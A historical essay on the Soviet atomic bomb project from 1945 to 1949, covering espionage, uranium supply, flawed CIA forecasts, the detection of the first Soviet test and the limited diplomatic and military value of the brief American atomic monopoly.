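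Extracting the plutonium from the reactor's uranium was a huge industrial task. Each tonne of uranium yielded about 100 grams, so a bomb, which Shamberg says needed 5 kilograms, would have taken about 50 tonnes. Dissolving and treating each tonne used more than 11 tonnes of nitric acid. The separation plant delivered its first product in February 1949, and a neighbouring plant finished the two plutonium hemispheres for the bomb at the beginning of August.

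The first Soviet atomic bomb exploded on a steel tower near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan at seven in the morning on 29 August 1949. Beria first wanted to hear from Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946, whether this one had looked the same. Beria and Kurchatov reported to Stalin that the explosion was equivalent to at least 10,000 tons of TNT. The Americans detected it within weeks and called it Joe-1, after Stalin. A Soviet government decree of June 1946 had called for experimental bombs by September 1947, so the test was almost two years late.

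### What the spies supplied and why the first bomb was a copy

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941. He volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union and refused payment for years. He worked at Los Alamos from August 1944. Kurchatov learned from his reports about the spontaneous fission of plutonium, which Soviet physicists could not discover because they had no samples. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb in October 1945.

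Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets independently in 1944, when he was 19. He told them he did not want their country to face blackmail after the war. He described the implosion bomb and the methods of purifying plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist who worked on the explosive lenses, passed on details of them and of the initiator, and George Koval, a radiation officer, also reported on initiators. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, handed over a tiny sample of uranium-235. By one Soviet estimate, the material passed to the Soviets totaled 10,000 typewritten pages. Decrypted Soviet cables later exposed Fuchs and Hall.

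Kurchatov feared that the documents might be a trick to send his scientists in the wrong direction, so it mattered that Hall's and Fuchs's accounts of the bomb supported each other. The weapons laboratory at Sarov, which Khariton directed from 1946, still spent a great deal of time on experiments and calculations to check that the design would work.

Khariton acknowledged publicly in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. He thought any other choice would have been irresponsible, because the country needed a bomb quickly and the American design had already worked. Beria, who did not fully trust Soviet scientists, also wanted the proven design. The scientists had personal reasons for caution. Veterans of the project described a list on which Beria had marked its leaders for execution if the test failed. Holloway does not believe the list existed, because nobody has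 found it, but he takes the story as good evidence of how the scientists saw their position.

A gun-type uranium bomb would have been easier to design. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviets would have built one first if the material had been available, but they got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The new diffusion plant could enrich uranium only to 75 per cent, while the bomb needed 94 per cent. Engineers reached 94 per cent by passing the product through a huge electromagnet at a second plant.

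The decision to copy the American bomb also delayed a better weapon. Soviet designers had started experiments on their own version in the spring of 1948 but had to slow down while they finished the copy. Their own bomb, tested in 1951, weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful.

### How much time espionage saved

Published estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from possibly nothing to about three years. In 1951 the American Congress's atomic energy committee concluded that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy "in the history of nations", as quoted in Time's *SPIES*. The committee wrote long before the Soviet archives opened, so it could not see how Kurchatov had used the material.

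After 1991, Russian intelligence veterans and physicists argued over how much the Soviet bomb owed to espionage. Former intelligence officers such as Pavel Sudoplatov maintained that the spies were its true creators, which shocked physicists who had never known they were working from an American design. The Russian foreign intelligence service eventually sided with the physicists and called its own contribution secondary. According to Shamberg, several Russian publications estimated that the American design saved the Soviet program one year.

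Ord reports that espionage is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because Soviet physicists learned from spies in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. Otherwise they might have had to wait 29 months, until the Smyth Report in August 1945. But their laboratory could not turn all of that head start into progress, because it had only a few dozen scientists and hardly any uranium.

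Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) suggests that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by two to three years. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without it, because the country already had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers. The 1951 date is plausible, since by then the programme had tested a bomb of its own design and had enough enriched uranium for a gun-type weapon. Espionage contributed to both achievements, because the designers already knew that implosion worked and the engineers had read American reports on gaseous diffusion. But the designers could have given their own design more attention if they had not also had to build a replica of the American bomb.

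Gordin is more sceptical. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he argues that the Soviets checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though the data certainly spared them a great deal of uncertainty. Zero seems too low, because checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. There is also good reason to doubt the larger estimates, because the designers had solved their main problems by January 1949 but the plutonium for the bomb was not ready until August. An earlier design would not have brought the test forward unless the reactor and the chemical plants had also been ready sooner. A saving of one to two years fits this timetable best.

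### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust to secure uranium for themselves and deny it to others. Groves led the effort. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how his staff secretly went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries to find out where the ore was. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 the Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the rich Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

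American forces also removed about 1,000 tonnes of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was about to become part of the Soviet zone, and on Groves's orders they bombed a plant near Berlin that had produced uranium metal for the German project.

Gordin writes that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The figure comes from a secret letter of 3 December 1945, in which Groves (1945) applied it only to the output of countries that were already producing. He estimated that the Trust's members and their partners held only 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that might be exploited if cost did not matter, with the rest in the Soviet Union and Argentina. He expected such deposits to matter in ten years or more, and thought that Soviet ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also told the Secretary of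 War that complete control of the world's supply was impossible.

Stalin did disregard the costs. The letter assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, which is about what Khariton and Kikoin had found at Neustadt. Before the war, uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it and most thought it was rare. Once governments started searching, they found it in many places. Some of the best new sources were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where the Trust could not buy anything.

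The policy still caused difficulty. Gordin considers the shortage a significant handicap, and Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where their uranium would come from. If Kurchatov was right about the Neustadt uranium, losing that one stock to the Americans would have delayed the first reactor until about the end of 1947. By 1948, however, the mines were supplying enough uranium for large-scale production. The Trust therefore made the first two or three years harder but could not have prevented a Soviet bomb for long.

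### Weighing the causes

Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible, and that proof probably did most to start the Soviet programme in earnest. Stalin's government had received spies' reports since 1941 but kept the project small. The war with Germany explains much of this, but it had already ended when Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 extra people. Three months later the bomb was the country's first priority. Hiroshima had also shown Stalin what the United States could threaten him with, and it is impossible to say how much each lesson contributed, since both came from the same event.

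Coercion explains how a ruined country could build the mines, reactors and plants in four years. Groves expected a long delay because of obstacles such as the ore shortage and damaged industry, and according to Gordin, these did slow the Soviets most. But Groves had not allowed for a ruler who could sacrifice civilian needs and force people to work on the bomb. Threats were less effective against technical problems. After Beria's ultimatum, engineers replaced motors and added machinery at the separation plant, but it still could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb.

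Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb and the ore shortage delayed it, each probably by a year or two at most. Better security would therefore have delayed the end of the American monopoly but not prevented it. If Holloway is right that the Soviets could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952, the monopoly would have lasted six or seven years instead of four.

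## Why American forecasts put the Soviet bomb years too late

Almost every American who made a forecast expected the atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. The CIA's last estimate before the Soviet test of 29 August 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, nearly four years too late. These forecasts influenced American decisions on diplomacy, demobilisation and the deployment of forces.

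### The forecasts of 1945 to 1949

Gordin collected forecasts by generals, scientists and politicians. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the official estimates through the agency's files.

| Date | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 3 years for the science; for the industry, 5 years of major effort or 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace |
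| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 5 to 20 years |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, to the House | perhaps 6 years |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | perhaps 2 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years, so about 1951 |
| 31 October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | between 1950 and 1953 |
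| 15 December 1947 | CIA | doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer | not for a long time |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

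Groves attached different conditions to each of his ranges. In October he said the time would depend on how hard the other country tried and how far it "threw security to the winds". He evidently thought secrecy would slow a project, since his longest forecast was for one in complete secrecy, but the Soviet project was both secret and fast. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were off by about two years. Oppenheimer called his own forecast "a bad guess" at a hearing in 1954.

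The official estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947. Its first forecast was a single paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons, and its analysts warned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork". The range of dates they gave missed the test by only four months. Steury found that later estimates became more precise but less accurate. In December 1947 the analysts leaned towards 1953 without naming a probable date, and in July 1948 they settled on mid-1953.

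The earliest date American forecasters considered possible improved from 1951 to mid-1950. But in a memorandum dated 6 July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible".

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence of the size of the Soviet programme came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the works reported in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it by truck to Berlin, labelled for a Soviet city. The news reached a small group of American intelligence officers who had worked for the Manhattan Project and were about to join the CIA's predecessor. One of them, Lowenhaupt, later wrote in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the group had been waiting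 for such a lead because German chemists had used calcium to make uranium metal during the war.

Calcium turns uranium compounds into metal by taking away the oxygen or fluorine. The calcium has to be very pure, because even traces of boron absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. By January 1947 the group knew that the Soviet Union wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. American firms made only three to five tons a year for purposes other than atomic energy, and German industry had never needed calcium that pure. Steury writes that Bitterfeld was already shipping 30 tons a month, but Lowenhaupt, his source, gives that figure as the amount the Soviets wanted.

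Each uranium atom in the compound needs two calcium atoms to free it, so 80 tons of calcium can yield at most 238 tons of uranium, or about three tons per ton of calcium. A more realistic yield is two tons. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt accordingly equates 30 tons of calcium a month with 60 tons of uranium metal. That figure is a capacity, not recorded output. In his article on Bitterfeld, he calculates 50 to 60 tons a month from the plants that engineers there were designing to be built in the Soviet Union.

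In June 1947 the analysts concluded from the calcium that the Soviet Union was apparently building two large reactors to make plutonium. But they believed it had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At 60 tons a month, this supply would have lasted less than four years. They trusted the ore figures, decided the country could not support so large a project, and reported that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt calls this "hubris", because nobody considered that Soviet planners might know more about their own uranium than the Americans did.

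A source inside the Bitterfeld works then supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where Nikolaus Riehl's group was making uranium metal. Later that year an American laboratory tested calcium samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough for making reactor uranium. By mid-1949 the analysts counted 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make about 1,500 tons of uranium. Their estimate of the ore supply allowed for only 850 tons of uranium, with an upper limit of 1,320. They still gave more weight to the ore estimate, and assumed one large reactor instead of two.

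The report of June 1947 shows that the estimating office's analysts considered the Bitterfeld intelligence and overruled it, although Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, writes that the office failed to consider it. British and American officers were sure enough of the calcium's purpose to plan sabotage. In 1948 they proposed adding boron rich in the isotope that absorbs neutrons to the calcium, and obtained the boron from an American plant. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year and their agent there lost his nerve, and the Soviet test then made the plan pointless.

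The amount of calcium showed how large the programme was, but not how soon it would produce a bomb. Another clue from Bitterfeld was relevant to the timing. In November 1946 the Soviet customers sent purity limits derived from theory alone. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and in February 1947 the customers replaced the limits with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt's group supposed that the new limits came from measurements on a partial model of a reactor, and continued to believe that the first real one started in mid- to late 1947.

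### What caused the error

The dates suggest that the analysts' mistake was to assume the Soviet programme had started its first reactor later than it had. Steury instead blames their use of the American timetable as a template. The Americans had taken about 31 and a half months to get from their first reactor, on 2 December 1942, to the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the first-reactor stage, and gave January 1950, 31 months later, as the earliest possible date for a bomb if Soviet progress matched the American. The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the Soviet test.

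The match is this close partly by luck, because the Soviet programme had its own advantages and troubles. Even so, the template worked well for the earliest date, and most of the error in that date came from misdating the first reactor. The other three years of error, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, came from the belief that Soviet engineers would work more slowly than the Americans had.

Willard Machle, who headed scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained after the Soviet test that estimates of Soviet ore had relied "entirely on geologic reasoning" from prewar data. That reasoning was wrong, but it cannot explain the forecast date by itself. The analysts estimated that two large reactors needed about 200 tons of uranium to start, well below what they thought the Soviet Union already had in 1947. In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves and of the bombs they might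 yield by 1955, but it still predicted the first bomb for mid-1953. The ore figures mainly limited how large a stockpile the analysts expected. They pushed back the predicted date of the first bomb indirectly, by making the whole programme look weak.

Other reports also suggested that the Soviet project was going slowly. Analysts believed that export controls had left Soviet laboratories short of equipment, and in 1948 the CIA told Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. This may well have been true, since the project missed its official deadline by almost two years, but it was still years ahead of the CIA's forecast.

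The analysts also followed the wrong kind of reactor. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate cites definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor as graphite does. Its author reasoned that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone. He had heard no rumour of reactor-grade graphite in the Soviet Union. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that the project had chosen graphite because it was quicker. Lowenhaupt points out that the strict limits on impurities in the Bitterfeld calcium also suggested graphite, since heavy-water reactors tolerate many more impurities, but nobody drew this conclusion.

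The CIA made no allowance for espionage. According to Steury, the estimating office still believed in July 1950, after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from its spies in the Manhattan Project. If espionage saved one to two years, allowing for it would have moved the most probable date to 1951 or 1952 and removed up to half of the error.

Secrecy between agencies made it harder to combine what different people knew. Gordin also describes how the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured early dates, while the Navy favoured late ones, which kept its role secure for longer. In early 1949 a committee of inquiry criticised the CIA for poor coordination in scientific intelligence. Yet the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, had all approved the July 1948 estimate. A joint committee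 that also included the Navy repeated it a year later. Sharing the forecast did not correct it because all these agencies accepted the same assumptions.

Gordin thinks the forecasts went wrong because forecasters rarely specified what they were predicting. Having the bomb could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device, building a stockpile or being able to strike American cities. People could therefore agree on "five years" while meaning different things, and those who said it in 1945 could say it again in 1947 and 1949. He includes the CIA in this pattern because its 1948 estimate predicted a bomb by mid-1953, five years later. But the agency's analysts had already named 1953 in 1946 and still named it in August 1949, when it was less than four years away. Gordin's explanation therefore fits the public debate better than it fits the CIA, whose analysts kept the same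 date while the evidence changed.

### Why the best-informed people tended to guess latest

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviet bomb later, and were less accurate, than people with less access. Groves, the clearest case, knew every part of the Manhattan Project and had a low opinion of Soviet scientists and engineers. As an engineer, he thought the real secret of the bomb lay in its factories and logistics. He also knew how much of the world's uranium the United States and Britain controlled, which was a closely guarded secret.

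Groves's secret information was mostly about obstacles, such as how hard the bomb had been to build and how little ore was on the market. It included almost nothing about Soviet progress, because the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union. Gordin adds that Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet espionage in his project but seems to have left it out of his forecasts.

Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and considered them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos. They were right, but their forecasts were more accurate than Groves's partly by luck. The obstacles Groves expected were real, and neither he nor the physicists foresaw that the Soviet Union would use coercion to overcome them.

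The pattern is based on a handful of people and has exceptions. Szilard and Bethe had worked on the Manhattan Project, though neither saw as much of it as Groves. William Laurence, a journalist with less access than Compton, also predicted 1952. Within a few months, Vandenberg changed his forecast from two years to no more than five.

### How filter flights revealed the test

The United States learned of the Soviet test because it had begun searching the air for radioactive debris. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission discovered in 1947 that nobody was watching for foreign tests, and that September the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the job to the air force. Oppenheimer doubted that anyone could collect fission products a thousand miles from an explosion. But according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the chemist Frederick Henriques calculated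 that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough to catch. American tests in the Pacific in 1948 confirmed his calculation.

Weather aircraft began regular flights with paper filters in the spring of 1949. One, a converted B-29 bomber flying from Japan to Alaska, brought back a filter that had spent three hours in the air at 18,000 feet. A radiation counter measured 85 counts a minute from the filter, above the alert level of 50. All 111 earlier alerts had had natural causes. Northrup and Rock, who described the episode in the CIA's internal journal in 1966, recall that a chart from the previous day's briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

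Burr dates the flight to 3 September, and the documents support that date, although another copy of his text, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, gives 1 September. In the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), written on 9 September, Hillenkoetter dates the first sample to 3 September. Northrup and Rock also remember the alert reaching Washington that Saturday evening.

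Over the next two weeks the air force flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Tracerlab, the company Henriques worked for, dissolved the filters and separated the fission products to find out when they had formed. An explosion creates these products in known proportions, and they decay at different rates. Barium-140, for example, loses half its radioactivity in about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 in about 64 days. If *R₀* is the ratio of their activities at the moment of fission and *R* is the ratio *t* days later, then

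*R* = *R₀* × 2^(−*t*/12.8 + *t*/64) = *R₀* × 2^(−*t*/16)

The ratio halves every 16 days, so measuring it gives the age of the debris. A reactor makes fission products over weeks or months, so different pairs of isotopes give different ages. The ages agreed in the samples, which pointed to a single explosion. The air force dated it to between 26 and 29 August. The debris also contained plutonium and ordinary uranium, and Tracerlab concluded that the device was probably a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

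The CIA was slow to accept the result. In his report of 9 September, Hillenkoetter listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause, along with a volcano, gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. That caution was reasonable after 111 false alarms. By 14 September, according to John Manley of Los Alamos, 95 per cent of the experts studying the data were convinced it was a bomb. Yet on 20 September the estimating office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to the office having so little contact with scientific intelligence.

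The detection system nearly lost funding that month. A review panel that had started work in the spring recommended cutting the system's research budget to less than the air force had already committed. The order to stop further spending went out while the samples were being analyzed, but officials had it reversed.

Truman's advisers met on 23 September to settle the wording and timing of an announcement. Some wanted to wait a few days for more complete chemical results. Then the president's aide Stephen Early took a telephone call and told the others that a rumour of the test would be public within an hour. Truman announced in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949), 25 days after the test, that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". The Soviet government had not known that the Americans could detect a test, and had hoped to keep this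 one secret so that the United States would not speed up its own weapons programme.

On 17 October Hillenkoetter told the atomic energy committee of Congress that the CIA's estimate had been wrong by only a few months, and that he did not think "we were taken by surprise". He was counting from mid-1950, the date he had described to Truman as remotely possible. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date in the estimates, mid-1953.

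## What the atomic monopoly was worth, and the shorter hydrogen bomb lead

The United States gained much less from its four-year atomic monopoly than the power of a single bomb would suggest. For most of that time it had few bombs and could not have used them quickly. Its planners did not expect an atomic attack to defeat the Soviet Union. The monopoly made American leaders more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, but there is no clear case in which it forced Stalin to give way.

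### A small stockpile that took days to assemble

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count of U.S. nuclear weapons for each year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher numbers.

| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
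| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official figures for 1946 to 1948 match the stockpile at the end of June, so the two series may differ partly because their counts are from different times of year. In both series, the United States had no more than about thirty bombs until 1948.

Few American officials knew how small the atomic stockpile was. When General Curtis LeMay asked about it in April 1947, Groves replied that he forced himself to forget the numbers. The United States probably had enough parts that month for seven bombs, none of them assembled. Someone who was present when Truman learned the true figure recalled that the president "looked grim and gray" (Abrahamson, 2002, *The Sandia Pioneers*).

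Crews could not keep the bombs assembled and ready. The standard model, the type dropped on Nagasaki, had batteries that took a day to charge and lasted three, and recharging them meant removing the outer casing. Heat from the plutonium could soften the surrounding explosive within hours. The polonium in the initiator lost half its radioactivity in about four months, so technicians had to take the core apart regularly to check it.

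Many of the civilian scientists who had assembled the wartime bombs had since gone home. In 1946 Groves set up an army unit at Sandia Base in New Mexico to learn the work. In November 1947 the unit flew six partly assembled bombs to an airfield in Utah, finished them there and handed them to a bomber group. The group dropped one over California without its plutonium, and the explosive went off at the right height.

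The exercise proved that soldiers could do the job, but there were still too few of them. In early 1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble each bomb. When the crisis over Berlin began that March, the only available team was in the Pacific preparing for a test, and it was doubtful whether the United States could have assembled 20 bombs in a month.

Bombers and trained crews were scarce too. At the end of 1946 only 23 aircraft modified to carry atomic bombs were operational, and in January 1948 the air force had six trained atomic crews. Its B-29s could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back, so an attack also depended on foreign bases. By January 1949 the air force had more than 120 modified bombers, but the crews were poorly trained. The aviator Charles Lindbergh flew with them for ten weeks in 1948 at the request of the air force's chief of staff, and reported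 that the average pilot was less skilled than an airline pilot.

### What planners expected an atomic attack to achieve

Early war plans called for far more bombs than existed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, the first joint plan, from 1946, required 196 bombs for 20 Soviet cities. The stockpile then held about ten. Trojan, the plan in force in early 1949, was closer to what the air force could carry out. It assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, including eight to Moscow and seven to Leningrad, and allowed about thirty days for the attack.

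In October 1948 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked for an evaluation of what this offensive would accomplish. Six officers from the army, navy and air force, under General Hubert Harmon, reported on 12 May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer the worst damage, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

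The officers did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to weaken its leaders' hold on the population. They thought it would convince most Soviet people that their government had told the truth about foreign powers, and increase their will to fight. They also expected that it would not seriously impair the Soviet forces' ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Those forces would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran out.

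These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, because the committee had instructions to leave the chances of delivery to another study. The forecast of Soviet morale, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) called an informed opinion, was less certain than the forecast of damage.

The committee still considered the bomb extremely valuable, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly, and it recommended preparing to deliver as many as possible. But it expected the bomb to help in a long war, and the Joint Chiefs planned for one. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the plan they approved in December 1949, in which the Western allies would lose most of Western Europe, try to hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945. Soviet planners apparently imagined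 much the same war.

### Attempts to turn the monopoly into influence

In Holloway's view, Truman used the bomb mainly to make Japan surrender, but he also believed it would help him deal with Stalin. The first opportunity came in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the victorious powers met in London to discuss the peace settlement. The Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet side more willing to compromise. But Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, so he adopted a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness", and his delegation became more stubborn.

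In 1946 the United States conditionally offered to give up its monopoly. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a United Nations committee, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and punish violations. No country could veto the punishment. The United States would surrender its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first.

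The military history site Weapons and Warfare calls the American offer generous but says Moscow distrusted it because the plan would have obstructed the Soviet project early on, while the Americans might have found a way to keep their arsenal at the end. The talks failed. The order of the steps was hard to settle because whichever side acted first would have had to trust the other to follow.

The most open use of the bomb for diplomacy came during the Berlin blockade. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the western sectors of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States and Britain supplied the western sectors by air. In July Truman sent one group of B-29s to West Germany and two to England. None of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. The only group that could carry one stayed in the United States on 24-hour alert, according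 to the official history of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and Truman refused to give the air force any atomic bombs.

Forrestal gave three reasons for the deployment, and the last two had little to do with Berlin. The deployment would show that the United States was serious, give the air force experience, and, perhaps most importantly, put the planes in England, where they could become "an accepted fixture" before the British changed their minds.

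Soviet forces did not interfere with the supply flights to Berlin, so the bombers may have helped keep the crisis from growing. The blockade still lasted another ten months, until the airlift had supplied the city through a winter. But American officials came to believe that their atomic diplomacy had worked. In July 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Truman sent B-29s to Britain and Guam, again without atomic bombs.

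Historians disagree about how much the monopoly restrained the Soviet Union and whether the Americans meant it to. Warren and Siracusa (2021), in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly*, write that all Western military strategies against possible Soviet aggression relied on the monopoly. The historian Russell Weigley thought that deterring war became American military policy after August 1945. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, objects that the war plans were designed to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, with deterrence as a secondary benefit. His evidence about the planners' intentions is good, but it does not settle how the bombs affected Stalin, who might have feared them whatever their purpose.

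Holloway argues that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. The bomb also gave the Americans confidence to make commitments abroad, above all the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This account fits the record best, since Stalin avoided war but conceded little in negotiations. No one can say how much of his caution came from the bomb. His country was also exhausted, and General Dwight Eisenhower told colleagues in April 1947 that the Russians would not start a war within five years except through stupidity or blunder.

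Stalin's behaviour after August 1949 is a partial test of whether the American monopoly had restrained him. If it had, he should have become bolder once it ended. On 24 September 1949, less than four weeks after the Soviet test, his government told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack the South. Stalin changed his mind by the end of January 1950, but Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more than the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until 28 December 1949. The American stockpile was growing fast by then and reached 299 weapons in 1950, so the United States had more usable atomic power a year after losing its monopoly than at any time during it.

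Even then, American leaders were reluctant to bargain with this power. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy review for Truman in April 1950, acknowledged that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to extract agreements from Moscow.

### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while the advantage lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both expressed versions of this idea. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the reasoning was that a preventive war should stop Stalin before he had atomic weapons, just as one should have stopped Hitler.

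American officers reached a similar conclusion from their ideas about air power. They believed that no defence could stop every bomber, so the only sure protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College from 1947, argued that an enemy who built a force intended to destroy the United States had already committed an act of war, which would make striking first self-defence.

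In December 1947 a board chaired by Karl Compton, the president of MIT, which had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific, recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could attack before an enemy did serious damage. As Gentile recounts, the Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider the change and marked the relevant passages for him, but he did not adopt it. He later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

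The best-known public calls for preventive war came only after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States never attacked the Soviet Union first. *NSC 68* expressed the same aversion, stating that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that allies would doubt its justice. It also predicted that such an attack would fail, because atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and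 a long war would ruin the countries that the United States wanted to protect.

The military objection was probably enough without the moral one. In 1946 and 1947, when the Soviet Union was furthest from having a bomb, the United States had very few bombs. By 1949 it had enough for the Trojan plan, but the Harmon committee did not expect that plan to stop the Soviet army. Mistaken forecasts of the Soviet bomb also made the question seem less urgent, since anyone who trusted the CIA's date of mid-1953 thought there were years left to decide.

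In a 1988–89 article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that preventive war thinking had been surprisingly widespread. He described the American nuclear advantage as a "wasting asset", one that loses value over time. Whoever holds a lead and expects to lose it has a reason to use it soon, even without wanting a fight, because waiting means facing the same rival later on worse terms.

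The American advantage could shrink even while the American arsenal grew. In 1949 the Soviet Union could not answer an atomic attack in kind. Once it had a few dozen bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, it could destroy American cities, and a larger American stockpile would not change that. *NSC 68* gave 1954 as the year the danger might become disastrous. It rejected war and recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied forces, in the hope of pushing that date back.

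### The hydrogen bomb as a second trial

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 prompted the United States to seek a new lead. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that it would develop the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Only a fission bomb could supply the extreme heat and pressure that fusion needs.

In a two-stage weapon, radiation from a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate second stage containing the fusion fuel. Designers can enlarge the second stage, so the weapon has almost no upper limit on its power. In a single-stage device, the fusion fuel is part of the fission bomb, which is simpler but limits how much fuel can burn.

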